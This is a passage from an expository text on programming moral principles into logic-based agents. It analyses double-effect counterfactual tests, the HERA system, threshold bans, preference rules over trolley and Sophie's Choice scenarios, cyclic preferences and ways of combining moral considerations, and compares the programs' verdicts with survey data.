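war_ends <- military_target_bombed.
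military_target_bombed <- tactical_bombing.
civilians_killed <- tactical_bombing.
```

The procedure follows the three steps of Judea Pearl's method for evaluating counterfactuals, but leaves out the probabilities. The program first finds the assumed action that explains what happened, here the bombing. It then adds an off switch to the rule for civilian deaths and uses it to prevent the deaths, leaving everything else in place. Finally, it derives the consequences again. Without civilian deaths, the terror bomber's enemy is not afraid and the war goes on, so the deaths were a means. The tactical bomber has still hit the military target, and the war still ends.

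The off switch has to cancel the deaths, not the bombing. If it cancelled the bombing, the war would go on in both cases and the test could not distinguish them.

In Loop Track, the counterfactual "if the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have survived" is true, so the doctrine of double effect forbids throwing the switch. The doctrine of triple effect requires a second counterfactual, "if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him", which is false when he is already standing on the loop and true when the agent pushed him there. The verdicts match those reached by inspection, and no ending has to be labelled. The programmer still has to specify the goal and which consequence is morally wrong.

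### The side track in the fog

Because the test works from the agent's own rules, its verdict can change when the agent learns something. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, put the loop in fog. The agent can see only part of the side track and takes it to be straight. In simplified form, its rules are:

```
five_saved <- track_straight, trolley_diverted.
five_saved <- track_loops, man_hit, man_heavy.
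track_straight <- foggy.
track_loops <- not foggy.
```

The remaining lines say that a diverted trolley hits anyone on the side track, and that a heavy man is standing there.

While it is foggy, the program uses the rule for a straight track to conclude that the five survive, and that rule does not depend on anyone being hit. The five still survive if the program cancels the hit, so the man's death is a side effect. Diverting the trolley is therefore permissible under double effect, as it is in Bystander.

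When the fog lifts, the agent adds `not foggy` to its knowledge. The track is now a loop, and only the rule for loops can save the five. That rule requires the trolley to hit the man. If the program cancels the hit, the five die, so the same diversion is now impermissible.

Saptawijaya and Pereira also let the agent defend its earlier decision. The agent considers the claim "had I known that the track loops, then if I had not diverted the trolley, the five would have been saved", and finds it false, because only the diversion could save them. This is a weak defence on its own, since double effect forbids some rescues even when there is no other way to save people. A better defence is that the diversion was permissible given what the agent knew at the time. Alternatively, the agent can appeal to triple effect as a justified exception to double effect.

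### Double effect in the HERA system

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) compute the distinction in a similar way in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library that evaluates an action against several moral principles, and the team runs it on a robot called IMMANUEL. HERA builds on *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas*, in which Bentzen (2016) reduced the question of whether double effect permits an action to whether a logical formula is true.

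A HERA model lists the actions, their consequences, an equation that makes each consequence true or false, what the agent intends by each action, and a whole-number utility for every item. One thing is a "but-for" cause of another if both are true and setting the cause to false makes the effect false. An action is then permissible under double effect if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself does not have negative utility.
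2. The agent intends no negative consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one positive consequence.
4. No negative consequence is a but-for cause of a positive one.
5. The consequences that the action causes have a positive total utility.

In the switch case, the man's death counts −1 and the survival of the five counts +5. Setting his death to false leaves the five alive, so the action meets the fourth condition, and HERA permits it.

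In another dilemma, a care robot tries to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief counts −1, but it motivates him to exercise, and his resulting good health counts +5. The numbers are the same as in the switch case, and the only relevant difference is the harm's place in the causal chain. Mr. Smith would not have become healthy without the false belief, so HERA forbids the lie.

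HERA puts the ban on using harm as a means and the weighing of consequences into one definition, while Pereira and Saptawijaya keep them in separate stages. HERA's weighing is also less strict, because the total must be positive but need not be the best available. HERA computes the fourth condition, but the second and third depend on a list of intended consequences that someone wrote as part of the input.

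The but-for definition gives a surprising result in a third dilemma. An overloaded boat is about to sink with four people aboard, and throwing the biggest of them into the sea would save the other three. HERA permits this under double effect because the man would drown anyway if he stayed, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. Many people might accept the verdict, since he has nothing to lose, but the reasoning is harder to accept because it also implies that a poisoner does not cause the death of someone who was about to die anyway.

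### When there are two sufficient causes

The counterfactual test for means fails in the same way as the but-for definition did with the two factories. Pereira and Saptawijaya give the example of a forest fire that a barbecue would have started even without the lightning.

Once the fog has lifted, the test forbids the agent to kill one heavy man on the loop as a means, but allows it to kill two. If the program cancels the hit on one of the two men, the other still stops the trolley. Neither hit is necessary to save the five, so the test classifies both deaths as side effects.

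Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this in an example where two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together. They treat the bombing as one joint action and cancel the deaths caused by both countries together. Without those deaths, the war does not end. The same method works on the loop, since the five die if the trolley hits neither man. In both cases, though, someone has to decide which harms to cancel together.

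Cancelling everything at once is not always right either. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extend double effect from single actions to whole plans. If a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, one has to cancel the light from both to see that the light was needed. But if a plan presses a toggle switch twice, cancelling both presses leaves the lamp as it was, while cancelling just one changes it. They therefore check every subset of the actions that produce the effect. The number of subsets doubles with each such action, and they prove that checking a plan in this way is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

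Even this definition does not count the deaths of the two men on the loop as a means if the model lists them as separate facts. The definition cancels one fact at a time, wherever it occurs, and each man's death is unnecessary as long as the other man dies.

Under the NESS test, which Sarmiento and colleagues turned into a logic program, each hit counts as a cause of the rescue because, together with the trolley being on the loop, it was enough to stop the trolley. Sarmiento and colleagues name HERA among the systems that rely on the but-for test and consider it unsuitable for such cases.

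A better account of causes still doesn't settle what the agent intended. Saptawijaya and Pereira continue the fog story with a man on the loop who is too light to stop the trolley. The agent pushes a heavy cart onto the track, not knowing that a heavy man is inside. They report that the five would not have survived if the trolley had not hit the hidden man, and they excuse the agent under triple effect because it pushed the cart and not the man. In the printed rules, however, the cart is heavy enough by itself, so the five survive even if the hit on the hidden man is cancelled. The counterfactual test should therefore already have classified his death as a side effect. The NESS test would count the hit on him as a cause of the rescue, since his weight was also enough. Neither test depends on whether the agent knew he was there.

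### Which fact counts as the harm

To cancel a harm, a program must identify exactly which fact to cancel. In the footbridge model by Lindner and colleagues, the big man is either on the bridge or dead on the track, and the trolley kills the five if he is on the bridge. Cancelling "dead on the track" puts him back on the bridge and the five die, so his death counts as a means.

If the model instead had separate facts for where the man is and whether he is alive, cancelling only his death would leave his body on the track, where it would still stop the trolley. His death would then be a side effect. Strictly speaking, Ian needs the man's body on the track but doesn't need him dead, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Lindner and colleagues would still forbid the push under double effect because they also give pushing itself a negative value, but the modeller chooses that value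 too.

The counterfactual programs avoid the problem by cancelling the hit instead of the death. This is sensible, but the programmer made that choice. Although the programs no longer use the label `i_kill`, part of the judgment it contained is now in how they divide the world into facts.

### A ban that no number can lift

The ban applies no matter how many lives a killing would save. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent" that states the same priority in English: "Beneficial outcomes never justify violating a moral constraint."

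*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes how the rule against using harm as a means went wrong in a smart home. The home's system, a reimplementation of HERA called Juno, was supposed to evacuate people from a fire at night. People's safety counted +10, and having the lights on counted −1 because of the electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so having them on was a means to safety. Double effect forbids using any negative consequence as a means, so the house did not evacuate anyone.

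The developers had missed this when they wrote the model, and they could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The electricity use, valued at −1, is then no longer a means to safety, so the evacuation becomes permissible even though nothing about the house has changed. A constraint against killing would not have had this problem, because it applies to one serious harm rather than to everything with a negative value.

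Threshold deontologists object to absolute bans even on killing. They accept that Ian may not shove one man to save five, but they think the ban gives way when enough lives are at stake. A programmer could write this as follows:

```
falsum <- intentional_killing, in_danger(N), N < 1000.
```

The Footbridge program would need a new fact for `in_danger`, because an integrity constraint checks one scenario at a time, and the scenario in which Ian shoves the man records that he saves the men but not how many. One version of Loop Track does record the number, as `save(5)`. The published ranking rules would also need a line for `i_kill` endings, which they don't have to compare while the ban is absolute.

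The obvious difficulty is that one more person on the track changes what Ian may do. He must let 999 people die, but he may push to save 1,000. A less obvious difficulty is that the ban disappears completely once the threshold is passed. If Ian could save 1,000 people by killing 900 others, the ranking would favour killing the 900.

A soft constraint handles that case better because it adds a penalty instead of deleting the scenario. Suppose each intentional killing counts as P extra deaths, where P is a number someone has to choose. Killing K people to save N then counts as K × (P + 1) deaths, and the agent does it only if N is larger. With P = 1,000, Ian would push one man to save 1,002 people but would not kill 900 to save 1,000.

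Absolute bans have another problem when every option breaks one. This can't happen in the trolley programs, because the agent can always watch and no rule classifies watching as intentional killing. It can happen under a stricter principle that Lindner and colleagues base on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm. Their principle forbids any plan that ends in harm another plan would have avoided. In the switch case, pulling the lever leads to one death that waiting would have avoided, and waiting leads to five that pulling would have avoided, so neither is permissible. The footbridge case has no permissible plan either. A robot without a permissible plan would presumably do nothing, although the principle forbids that too.

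An agent that ranks its principles can always choose an action. In their earlier work on uncrewed aircraft, Dennis and Fisher ordered ethical principles by how bad it is to violate each, so that an agent with no ethical option could take the least unethical one. They also built a robot governor that ranks tasks by Asimov's three laws. They verified it with a model checker, a program that searches all possible cases. For every possible ordering of two or three tasks, the governor chose a task that broke the third law only if the alternatives broke the first or the second.

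Ranking does not answer the threshold objection, though. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow ranked norms, includes a chain that ranks avoiding personal harm to humans first and minimising the number of humans harmed second. If every option involves personal harm to a human, the agent can choose by the number harmed. But if Ian can avoid personal harm by watching, he must watch under this chain, even if there are five million people on the track instead of five.

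### Quick bans and slow weighing

Saptawijaya and Pereira connect the two stages of their programs to the dual-process model in psychology, associated with Joshua Greene. According to this model, an automatic emotional process makes people refuse to push the man off the footbridge, and slower, controlled reasoning makes them accept throwing the switch to save more lives. The constraints in the programs correspond to the quick reaction. The a posteriori preferences correspond to the slow reasoning, since the agent has to work out the consequences before it can compare them.

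The match is only approximate, because the agent also has to work out consequences before it can apply the ban, since `intentional_killing` depends on how the scenario ends. The counterfactual test takes even more work, as the program must derive the consequences again with the harm cancelled. The complexity results of Lindner and colleagues partially support the mapping. Checking that a plan contains no intrinsically bad action is quick, taking time proportional to the plan's length. Checking double effect is co-NP-complete, and checking that no other plan has a better outcome is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. An agent can therefore apply a ban on certain kinds of action by something like a reflex, but it needs causal reasoning to apply a ban on using harm as a means.

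Saptawijaya and Pereira's later system, QUALM, has another candidate for the quick process, tabling, which is a Prolog technique for storing and reusing answers. Once an agent has worked out which action a moral principle allows, it can look up the result in a compatible situation instead of reasoning again. The quick response therefore comes from earlier slow reasoning rather than conflicting with it. This is closer to a competing view in psychology, which Saptawijaya and Pereira also describe. On that view, emotion and reasoning about moral rules work together even when people refuse to push the man, although people often can't state the rule they are following.

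Later work doesn't divide people neatly into the two kinds of judgment either. Lindner and colleagues concluded from their research with IMMANUEL that human moral reasoning is very diverse and goes beyond the split between utilitarian and deontological views. *MoralityGym* keeps the dual-process model but puts both kinds of norm in one chain, on the grounds that people strongly resist causing direct harm and are more willing to make trade-offs when the harm is indirect.

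A norm against direct harm differs from a norm against using people. If "direct" means hands-on, the norm against direct harm would let Victor throw the switch in Drop Man, which the constraint on intentional killing forbids.

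## Preference rules that compare two outcomes

The ban on intentional killing applies to each scenario separately, but a preference for fewer deaths requires comparing two. A rule inside the program can't make that comparison because each scenario is a separate stable model. The model in which the man on the side track dies, for example, does not contain the five deaths that would follow from watching. Pereira, Lopes and Dell'Acqua therefore apply such preferences after the program has generated its scenarios, in *Pre and Post Preferences over Abductive Models*.

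### The general form

Pereira and Han, in *Evolution Prospection in Decision Making* (2009), write a preference between two candidate decisions like this:

```
Ai << Aj <- holds_given(Li, Ai), holds_given(Lj, Aj).
```

Ai and Aj are decisions, and Li and Lj are consequences. The condition `holds_given(Li, Ai)` means that Li follows from Ai without any further action, as in inspection. The agent therefore prefers Ai to Aj if Li follows from Ai and Lj follows from Aj.

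One of their examples is a traveller called John, whose mother falls ill before his flight. To stay at home with her, he can either cancel his ticket or lose the money he paid for it:

```
Ai << Aj <- holds_given(cancel_ticket, Ai),
            holds_given(lose_money, Aj).
```

This rule contains no numbers, and it has no effect on a decision that leads to neither.

A programmer can add a numerical test, or any other test that Prolog can run:

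```
Ai << Aj <- holds_given(die(N), Ai),
            holds_given(die(K), Aj), N < K.
```

The agent now prefers whichever decision leads to fewer deaths. The rule contains no specific actions, so it still works if someone adds more options, as long as the program derives a number of deaths for each.

### The Bystander rule

The trolley programs are older than this notation. In ACORDA, the programmer defines a predicate called `select`, which takes the list of scenarios and returns the ones to keep. With longer variable names, the main clause that Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote for the trolley cases is:

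```
select([This|Rest],All,Kept) :-
    member(end(die(Deaths)),This),
    member(Other,All),
    member(end(save_men,ni_kill(Killed)),Other),
    Deaths > Killed,
    select(Rest,All,Kept).
```

`This` is the scenario being examined, `Rest` holds the scenarios still to come, `All` is the full original list, and `Kept` collects the scenarios to keep. The clause applies if people die in `This` and another scenario saves the men and unintentionally kills fewer people. It then moves on to the next scenario without adding `This` to `Kept`.

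A second clause does the reverse, dropping a scenario in which the agent acts if watching would lead to no more deaths than acting. The last clause keeps any scenario. Prolog tries the clauses in order, so its first answer keeps only the scenarios that neither of the first two clauses drops.

In the Bystander case, the full list contains watching, which leads to five deaths, and throwing the switch, which leads to one. The first clause drops watching because five is more than one. The second clause would drop throwing the switch only if five were less than or equal to one, so throwing the switch stays on the list.

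In their shorter paper, Pereira and Saptawijaya express the same preferences in two rules, shown here with the same variable names:

```
elim([end(die(Deaths))]) <-
    exists([end(save_men,ni_kill(Killed))]),
    Deaths > Killed.
elim([end(save_men,ni_kill(Killed))]) <-
    exists([end(die(Deaths))]),
    Deaths =< Killed.
```

The list after `elim` describes the scenario to delete, and the list after `exists` describes another scenario that must be available. The programmer no longer has to write out how Prolog goes through the list.

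In the shorter paper, the programmer can also put any number of people on the side track. The agent throws the switch if four people are there and watches if there are six. With five, the deaths are equal, and the `=<` in the second rule deletes the option of throwing the switch, so the agent watches. This fits double effect, which requires a *greater* good.

### Choosing between two side tracks

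The rule works less well when the agent has more than one way to act. Suppose the switch can send the trolley down either of two side tracks, with one man on the left track and two on the right. None of these men would stop the trolley, so both killings count as unintentional. Doing nothing ends in `die(5)`, switching left in `ni_kill(1)`, and switching right in `ni_kill(2)`.

The first `elim` rule deletes the option of watching, since five deaths are more than one. The second would delete a diversion only if that diversion killed five or more people. Both diversions therefore remain, and the agent has no reason to prefer the track with one man on it.

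Each rule compares acting with not acting, and neither compares one action with another. A third rule would fix this:

```
elim([end(save_men,ni_kill(K))]) <-
    exists([end(save_men,ni_kill(J))]), K > J.
```

The program needs a third rule because it writes its endings in different forms. Pereira and Saptawijaya gave watching its own form because it is an omission with only a bad consequence, while throwing the switch has a purpose as well as a harm. This preserves a morally relevant distinction, but the ranking then needs a rule for every combination of forms. With `die`, `ni_kill` and `i_kill` there are six combinations, counting those in which both endings have the same form. Pereira and Han avoid the problem by writing `die(N)` for every option, so one rule covers them all.

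### Holding the circumstances fixed

Another problem appears in the Footbridge variant where either a man or a rock is next to Ian. The program covers both situations at once, and three scenarios remain after the ban:

| What is next to Ian | What Ian does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The man | Watches | 5 |
| The rock | Watches | 5 |
| The rock | Shoves the rock | 0 |

The Bystander rule would delete both scenarios in which Ian watches, because fewer people die if he shoves the rock. This is right if Ian is next to the rock, but if he is next to the man, he has no rock to shove, and deleting the scenario in which he watches leaves him without any decision.

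Pereira and Saptawijaya replace the rule in this case with a single line:

```
elim([end(die(N)),stand_near(rock)]).
```

The line deletes any scenario in which people die while a rock is within reach. The two scenarios that remain are the right ones, but the line deletes a scenario because of what it contains, as an integrity constraint does, without comparing it to another. The programmer had already made the comparison, knowing that shoving the rock would kill nobody. If six workers were standing where the rock would land, the line would still delete the scenario in which Ian only watches, and he would kill six people to save five.

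A rule that holds the circumstances fixed would keep the comparison:

```
elim([end(die(N)),stand_near(X)]) <-
    exists([end(save_men,ni_kill(K)),stand_near(X)]),
    N > K.
```

The rule compares two scenarios only if X is the same object in both. It deletes watching beside the rock in favor of shoving the rock. It could delete watching beside the man only in favor of another scenario with the man there, and the ban has already removed the only one, shoving the man. If shoving the rock would kill six people, the rule would no longer delete watching beside the rock.

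The same precaution is necessary whenever one program covers several situations. A stable model describes both the agent's actions and the state of the world, but the agent chooses only its actions. It makes no sense for Ian to reject an option because he would have had a better one in a different place.

### Sophie's choice

Pereira and Han apply two preferences in turn to a case from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, both will die. She has an equal duty to save each child but can save only one.

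The program gives her four candidate decisions: let both die, choose the first child to die, choose the second, or flip a coin. These are the rules for the consequences:

```
die(2) <- letting_both_die.
die(1) <- choose.
die(1) <- flip.
pr(feel_guilty, 1) <- kill(X).
pr(feel_guilty, 0.5) <- flip_a_coin.
```

The last two lines give the probability that Sophie will feel guilty, which is 1 if she chooses a child herself and 0.5 if she leaves the choice to the coin. Her first priority is fewer deaths, and her second is a lower probability of guilt.

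The preference about deaths removes the option of letting both children die. The other three options lead to one death each, so this preference does not rank one above another. The preference about guilt then removes the two options in which Sophie chooses a child, so she flips the coin.

Only the order of the two guilt numbers matters. If the coin had a guilt value of 0.99, she would still flip it. The program has no rule about fairness, so it would choose the coin even if the coin were weighted. Someone else might recommend the coin because it gives each child an equal chance.

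If Sophie has a special reason to save the first child, the program no longer lets her choose that child to die or flip the coin. She can then let both die or choose the second child to die, and the preference about deaths selects the latter. If she has a special reason to save each child, the rules let her flip the coin but not choose either child, so she flips it.

### Reversing the order of the rules

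The program gives no probability of guilt for letting both children die. Suppose someone adds one, and sets it at 0.2 because Sophie would blame the guard:

| Decision | Deaths | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Let both die | 2 | 0.2 |
| Choose one child | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin | 1 | 0.5 |

If the program compares deaths first, it eliminates letting both children die before it compares guilt, so Sophie still flips the coin. If it compares guilt first, letting both die has the lowest value, 0.2, so the program eliminates every other option before it compares deaths, and both children die.

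A value of 0.49 would have had the same effect, because any difference on the first preference, however small, determines the choice. The programmer therefore makes a moral judgment by ordering the preferences.

In Pereira and Han's program as written, reversing the order of the preferences does not change the result. The guilt preference can compare two decisions only if both have a guilt value, and letting both die has none. When this preference comes first, the coin eliminates the two choices, but letting both die survives because nothing can beat it on guilt. The preference about deaths then eliminates it.

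A missing guilt value is therefore different from a value of zero. If letting both die had a guilt of zero, it would win whenever guilt came first, but without a value it can neither win nor lose on guilt.

This makes omissions in a program hard to notice, since an option can survive just because someone forgot to state its consequences. If the line `die(2) <- letting_both_die` were missing, nothing could beat letting both die on deaths or guilt, and it would be as good a decision as the coin. The Footbridge program avoids this by stating explicitly that shoving the rock causes `kill(0)`.

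### Deleting options one pair at a time

Pereira and Han also print a procedure for applying the preferences. They wrote it for comparing whole courses of action, but say that single decisions work in a similar way. With simpler names, its main part is:

```
T = true
for each preference p, most important first:
    while T = true and more than one option remains:
        for each pair (A, B) of remaining options:
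            if p prefers A to B:
                delete B and restart the while-loop
        T = false
```

The program takes the most important preference and looks for a pair in which one option beats the other. It deletes the loser and repeats the search among the remaining options. When it can't delete any more options using that preference, the program should go on to the next one. It stops early if only one option is left.

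The flag T controls when to stop searching with the current preference. The program sets T to true once, at the beginning, and to false when the first preference has nothing left to delete. It never resets T to true, so the while-loop for the second preference ends before checking any pairs.

In Sophie's case, the procedure as printed would delete the option of letting both children die and then stop, leaving the coin toss and the two options of choosing a child. Pereira and Han report that only the coin toss remains, so the printed procedure probably contains a misprint. Moving `T = true` inside the outer loop, which resets the flag for each preference, gives their result.

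### When preferences run in a circle

Even with that correction, the order in which the program examines the pairs can affect the result, unless each preference is a proper ordering, such as preferring fewer deaths. In a proper ordering, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so the program can delete B before comparing it with C and still eliminate C.

The general form does not require a proper ordering. Pereira and Han leave it to the user to guarantee whatever order properties the application needs. They allow preferences to depend on almost anything, including the order in which the program generated the options. The 2007 paper by Pereira and colleagues was stricter about preferences between actions. An agent that prefers coffee to tea must not also prefer tea to coffee, and if it prefers tea to water, it must also prefer coffee to water.

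Preferences that look reasonable can easily fail to carry over. Suppose an agent can send a trolley down one of three tracks:

| Track | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 30 |
| Middle | 2 | 20 |
| South | 3 | 10 |

The estimates of deaths might be wrong by one, so the programmer doesn't want a difference of one to decide the choice. The agent therefore prefers the outcome with fewer deaths if the numbers differ by at least two, and the one with fewer injuries otherwise. The general form can express this as a single rule with a numerical test that compares the two death counts.

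The middle track now beats the north track, because the deaths differ by only one and there are fewer injuries. The south track beats the middle track for the same reason. But the north track beats the south track, because it has two fewer deaths. Every track loses to one of the others, and the winner depends on the first comparison the program makes:

| First comparison | Deleted first | Deleted second | Winner |
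|---|---|---|---|
| Middle beats north | North | Middle | South |
| South beats middle | Middle | South | North |
| North beats south | South | North | Middle |

The agent could therefore cause one death or three, depending on how someone happened to list the tracks. Its output would not show this, because the procedure returns a single winner in each case.

A `select` predicate written like the one for the Bystander case would behave differently, because it compares each scenario with the full original list, including scenarios it has already dropped. Every track loses to another on that list, so `select` would drop all three and leave the agent with no decision. If the agent has to act immediately, this is worse for the people on the tracks, but it exposes the fault in the preferences.

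A qualitative rule can rank an option above itself. Suppose John could cancel his ticket and still lose the money. This decision has both of the outcomes that his rule compares, so the rule ranks it above itself. The printed procedure goes through all pairs, including each option paired with itself, and could delete the decision for that reason. A programmer can prevent this by requiring the two options to be different, but has to check separately for cycles involving two or more options.

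### What the trolley programs chose

Pereira and Saptawijaya ran their programs on the six trolley cases and some variants. They report which scenarios remained after the ban and which remained after the preferences:

| Case | After the ban | After the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Watch; throw the switch | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge, man and rock both there | Watch; shove the rock | Shove the rock |
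| Footbridge, man or rock there | Watch beside the man; watch beside the rock; shove the rock | Watch beside the man; shove the rock |
| Loop Track, man on one loop and rock on another | Watch; divert towards the rock | Divert towards the rock |
| Loop Track, man or rock on the loop | Watch with the man there; watch with the rock there; divert towards the rock | Watch with the man there; divert towards the rock |
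| Loop Track under triple effect, man on the loop or nobody | Watch or divert in either situation | Divert with the man there; watch with nobody there |
| Man-in-front | Watch; throw the switch | Throw the switch |
| Drop Man | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | Watch; throw the switch | Throw the switch |

In Drop Man, the ban leaves only one scenario, so the preferences have no effect. The same is true of Footbridge and of Loop Track under double effect when only the man is there. In most of the other comparisons, the agent chooses between five deaths and one, or between five and none. The runs therefore provide little evidence of how the preferences rank outcomes that are nearly equal. The exception is the empty loop, where watching and diverting both lead to five deaths and the agent watches.

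The printed rules don't produce all of these results. In the variant with a man or a rock on the loop, the endings contain `save(5)`, but the rules for both the ban and the ranking check for `save_men`. As printed, the ban would not remove the scenario in which the agent diverts the trolley towards the man, and the ranking would delete nothing. Under triple effect, the ending `standing_hitting` doesn't include the number of deaths, so the printed ranking would keep all four scenarios. Pereira and Saptawijaya presumably adapted the rules for these runs, as they did for Footbridge. The reported choices are sensible, but they don't come from one fixed set of preferences applied to every case.

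### Do most people agree?

Pereira and Saptawijaya conclude that the results agree with what most people say in experiments. They compare the results with a list of verdicts from *Universal moral grammar*, giving each verdict only as "permissible" or "impermissible". The list marks the action in Loop Track as impermissible.

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) give percentages for four of the cases in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. John Mikhail, who wrote *Universal moral grammar*, was a co-author. About 5,000 website visitors judged whether it was permissible to sacrifice one person to save five. In their version of Bystander, the person who can turn the train is a passenger on it.

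For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues put three of the cases to 70,000 people on another website. They asked what the man in the picture should do, and their figures are averages of the results for each country.

| Case | Program's choice under double effect | Called the sacrifice permissible, 2007 | Chose the sacrifice, 2020 |
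|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Throw the switch | 89% | 81% |
| Man-in-front | Throw the switch | 72% | Not asked |
| Loop Track | Watch | 56% | 72% |
| Footbridge | Watch | 11% | 51% |

Most respondents in both surveys supported diverting the trolley in Loop Track. The 95% confidence interval for support was 53% to 59% in the 2007 survey, and support was much stronger in the 2020 survey. The double-effect program therefore disagrees with most respondents on this case, while the triple-effect program agrees with them.

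The 2020 figure for Footbridge also makes that case less clear. Half of the respondents would push the man, although only 11% called pushing him permissible in 2007. The questions were different, and neither sample was representative. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their respondents were young, college-educated men. They also cite evidence that people have become more willing in recent decades to accept the sacrifice in dilemmas like Footbridge.

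The order of the cases is more stable than the percentages. In all 42 countries, respondents chose the sacrifice most often in Bystander, less often in Loop Track and least often in Footbridge. The double-effect program can't reproduce this order because it forbids the action in both Loop Track and Footbridge. The triple-effect program can't either, because it permits the action in both Bystander and Loop Track.

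Using the man as a means affects people's judgments. Hauser and colleagues designed Loop Track and Man-in-front to differ only in this respect, and people's judgments of them differ by 16 percentage points. But judgments of Loop Track and Footbridge differ by 45 points, although the man's body stops the trolley in both. Something else must explain most of that gap. Hauser and colleagues point out that pushing the man involves physical contact and creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one, but the programs have no rule for either difference.

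### What a match can show

When the programs agree with the surveys, this is weak evidence about how people judge, because the programmer wrote part of the verdict into the rules. Changing one label in the Loop Track program would make it agree with most respondents, and since it can be made to match either result, a match can't show which principle people follow.

Still, Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs label killings with the same two rules in every case except Bystander and the triple-effect variant, one for humans who stop or slow the trolley and one for objects. These rules reproduce all five verdicts taken from Mikhail for the other cases. So a short statement of double effect can produce those verdicts from different facts about tracks, bridges and rocks, although the programmer also chose how to describe those facts.

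People and programs could also reach the same verdicts by different reasoning. When Hauser and colleagues asked people to justify their judgments, most could not give a reason that accounted for those judgments. Hauser and colleagues take this to mean that people may follow double effect without being aware of it. A program applies the principle explicitly, and someone can trace its choice to the rule that deleted the alternative.

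A harder test would fix the rules before anyone looked at the answers. The 2007 survey had 19 scenarios, and Hauser and colleagues analysed only four of them in the paper. A programmer could use those four to write one set of causal rules, one ban and one set of preferences, then describe the other 15 scenarios without changing the rules. If the program still agreed with most respondents, that would be evidence for the principle in its rules, because the programmer could not have written the rules to fit those answers.

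## Combining several moral considerations into one choice

Most of the trolley programs compare outcomes only by the number of deaths. Pereira and Han gave Sophie a second consideration, guilt, but she used it only to choose between options with the same number of deaths. When several considerations favour different actions, the choice depends on the rule that combines them.

Suppose a river has flooded and five people are waiting on a roof. The rescue agent has also promised a woman who is already safe that it will fetch her dog by evening. The agent can take one of three boats. A fast launch would save all five people, but it is too big for the woman's street, so it couldn't fetch the dog, and its owner has refused to lend it. A fishing boat would save four people and fetch the dog on time, but nobody can reach its owner. The rescue service's own dinghy is slow, so it would save three people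 and fetch the dog late.

| Boat | Lives saved | Consent | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5 | 0 (the owner refused) | 0 (broken) |
| Fishing boat | 4 | 1 (nobody could ask the owner) | 2 (kept on time) |
| Dinghy | 3 | 2 (the owner agreed) | 1 (kept late) |

### Four rules and their answers

Let sᵢ(a) be the score of action a on consideration i, wᵢ the weight of that consideration, and tᵢ the lowest acceptable score on it.

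| Rule | Formal statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Choose the action a with the largest w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + w₃s₃(a) | Fishing boat, if every weight is 1 |
| Lexicographic ordering | a beats b if sᵢ(a) > sᵢ(b) on the most important consideration where they differ | Launch, if lives come first |
| Dominance | a beats b if sᵢ(a) ≥ sᵢ(b) for every i, and sᵢ(a) > sᵢ(b) for at least one | All three boats remain |
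| Minimum thresholds | a is acceptable if sᵢ(a) ≥ tᵢ for every i | Dinghy, if the minimums are 3, 2 and 1 |

The fishing boat wins with a weighted sum of 7, against 6 for the dinghy and 5 for the launch. Adding weighted scores assumes that a fixed amount of one good makes up for a fixed amount of another. In this case, the difference between an owner who refused and an owner nobody could ask is worth exactly one life. The launch wins if each life counts for more than three points, and the dinghy wins if consent weighs more than lives and the promise together. The result also depends on the numbers assigned to the levels of consent. If an owner's agreement scored 4 instead of 2, the dinghy would win with 8 points, even though the three levels would stay in the same order.

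A lexicographic ordering uses only the order of the scores, so renumbering the levels in the same order doesn't change the choice. It doesn't need a common scale for lives and consent, but it assumes that even the smallest difference on a more important consideration outweighs any difference on the less important ones. The agent takes the dinghy if consent ranks first and the fishing boat if the promise does.

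Dominance does not require weighing lives against consent, so it rests on the fewest assumptions about unlike goods, but it often settles the fewest choices. It can still rule out an option such as doing nothing, which would save nobody, respect every owner and break the promise, for scores of 0, 2 and 0. The dinghy is at least as good on all three considerations and better on two, so it dominates doing nothing.

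Each score is compared with a minimum for the same consideration, so the programmer has to decide how much of each good is enough, but not how many lives consent is worth. If the minimum for consent drops to 1, the fishing boat and the dinghy both pass, and the rule doesn't determine which to choose. If the minimum for consent stays at 2 and the minimum for lives rises to 4, no boat passes.

### Weights in a robot, ranks in an aircraft

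Robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory have used a weighted sum to choose between actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how such a robot simulates what it and the people around it would do next. The robot scores each option by how close people would come to danger, how close it would come to danger itself, and how close it would get to its goal. It then weights and adds these scores and takes the best option.

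In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield replaced the numbers in an early version of this system with logical rules so that they could verify it. The rules compared outcomes by how bad they were and whether a human or a robot suffered them. Logical rules are easier to check and explain, and Dennis and Fisher use this as a general argument against treating ethics as numerical optimisation. People may tolerate a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation, but they are less likely to accept a system that violates their privacy and can't give a reason.

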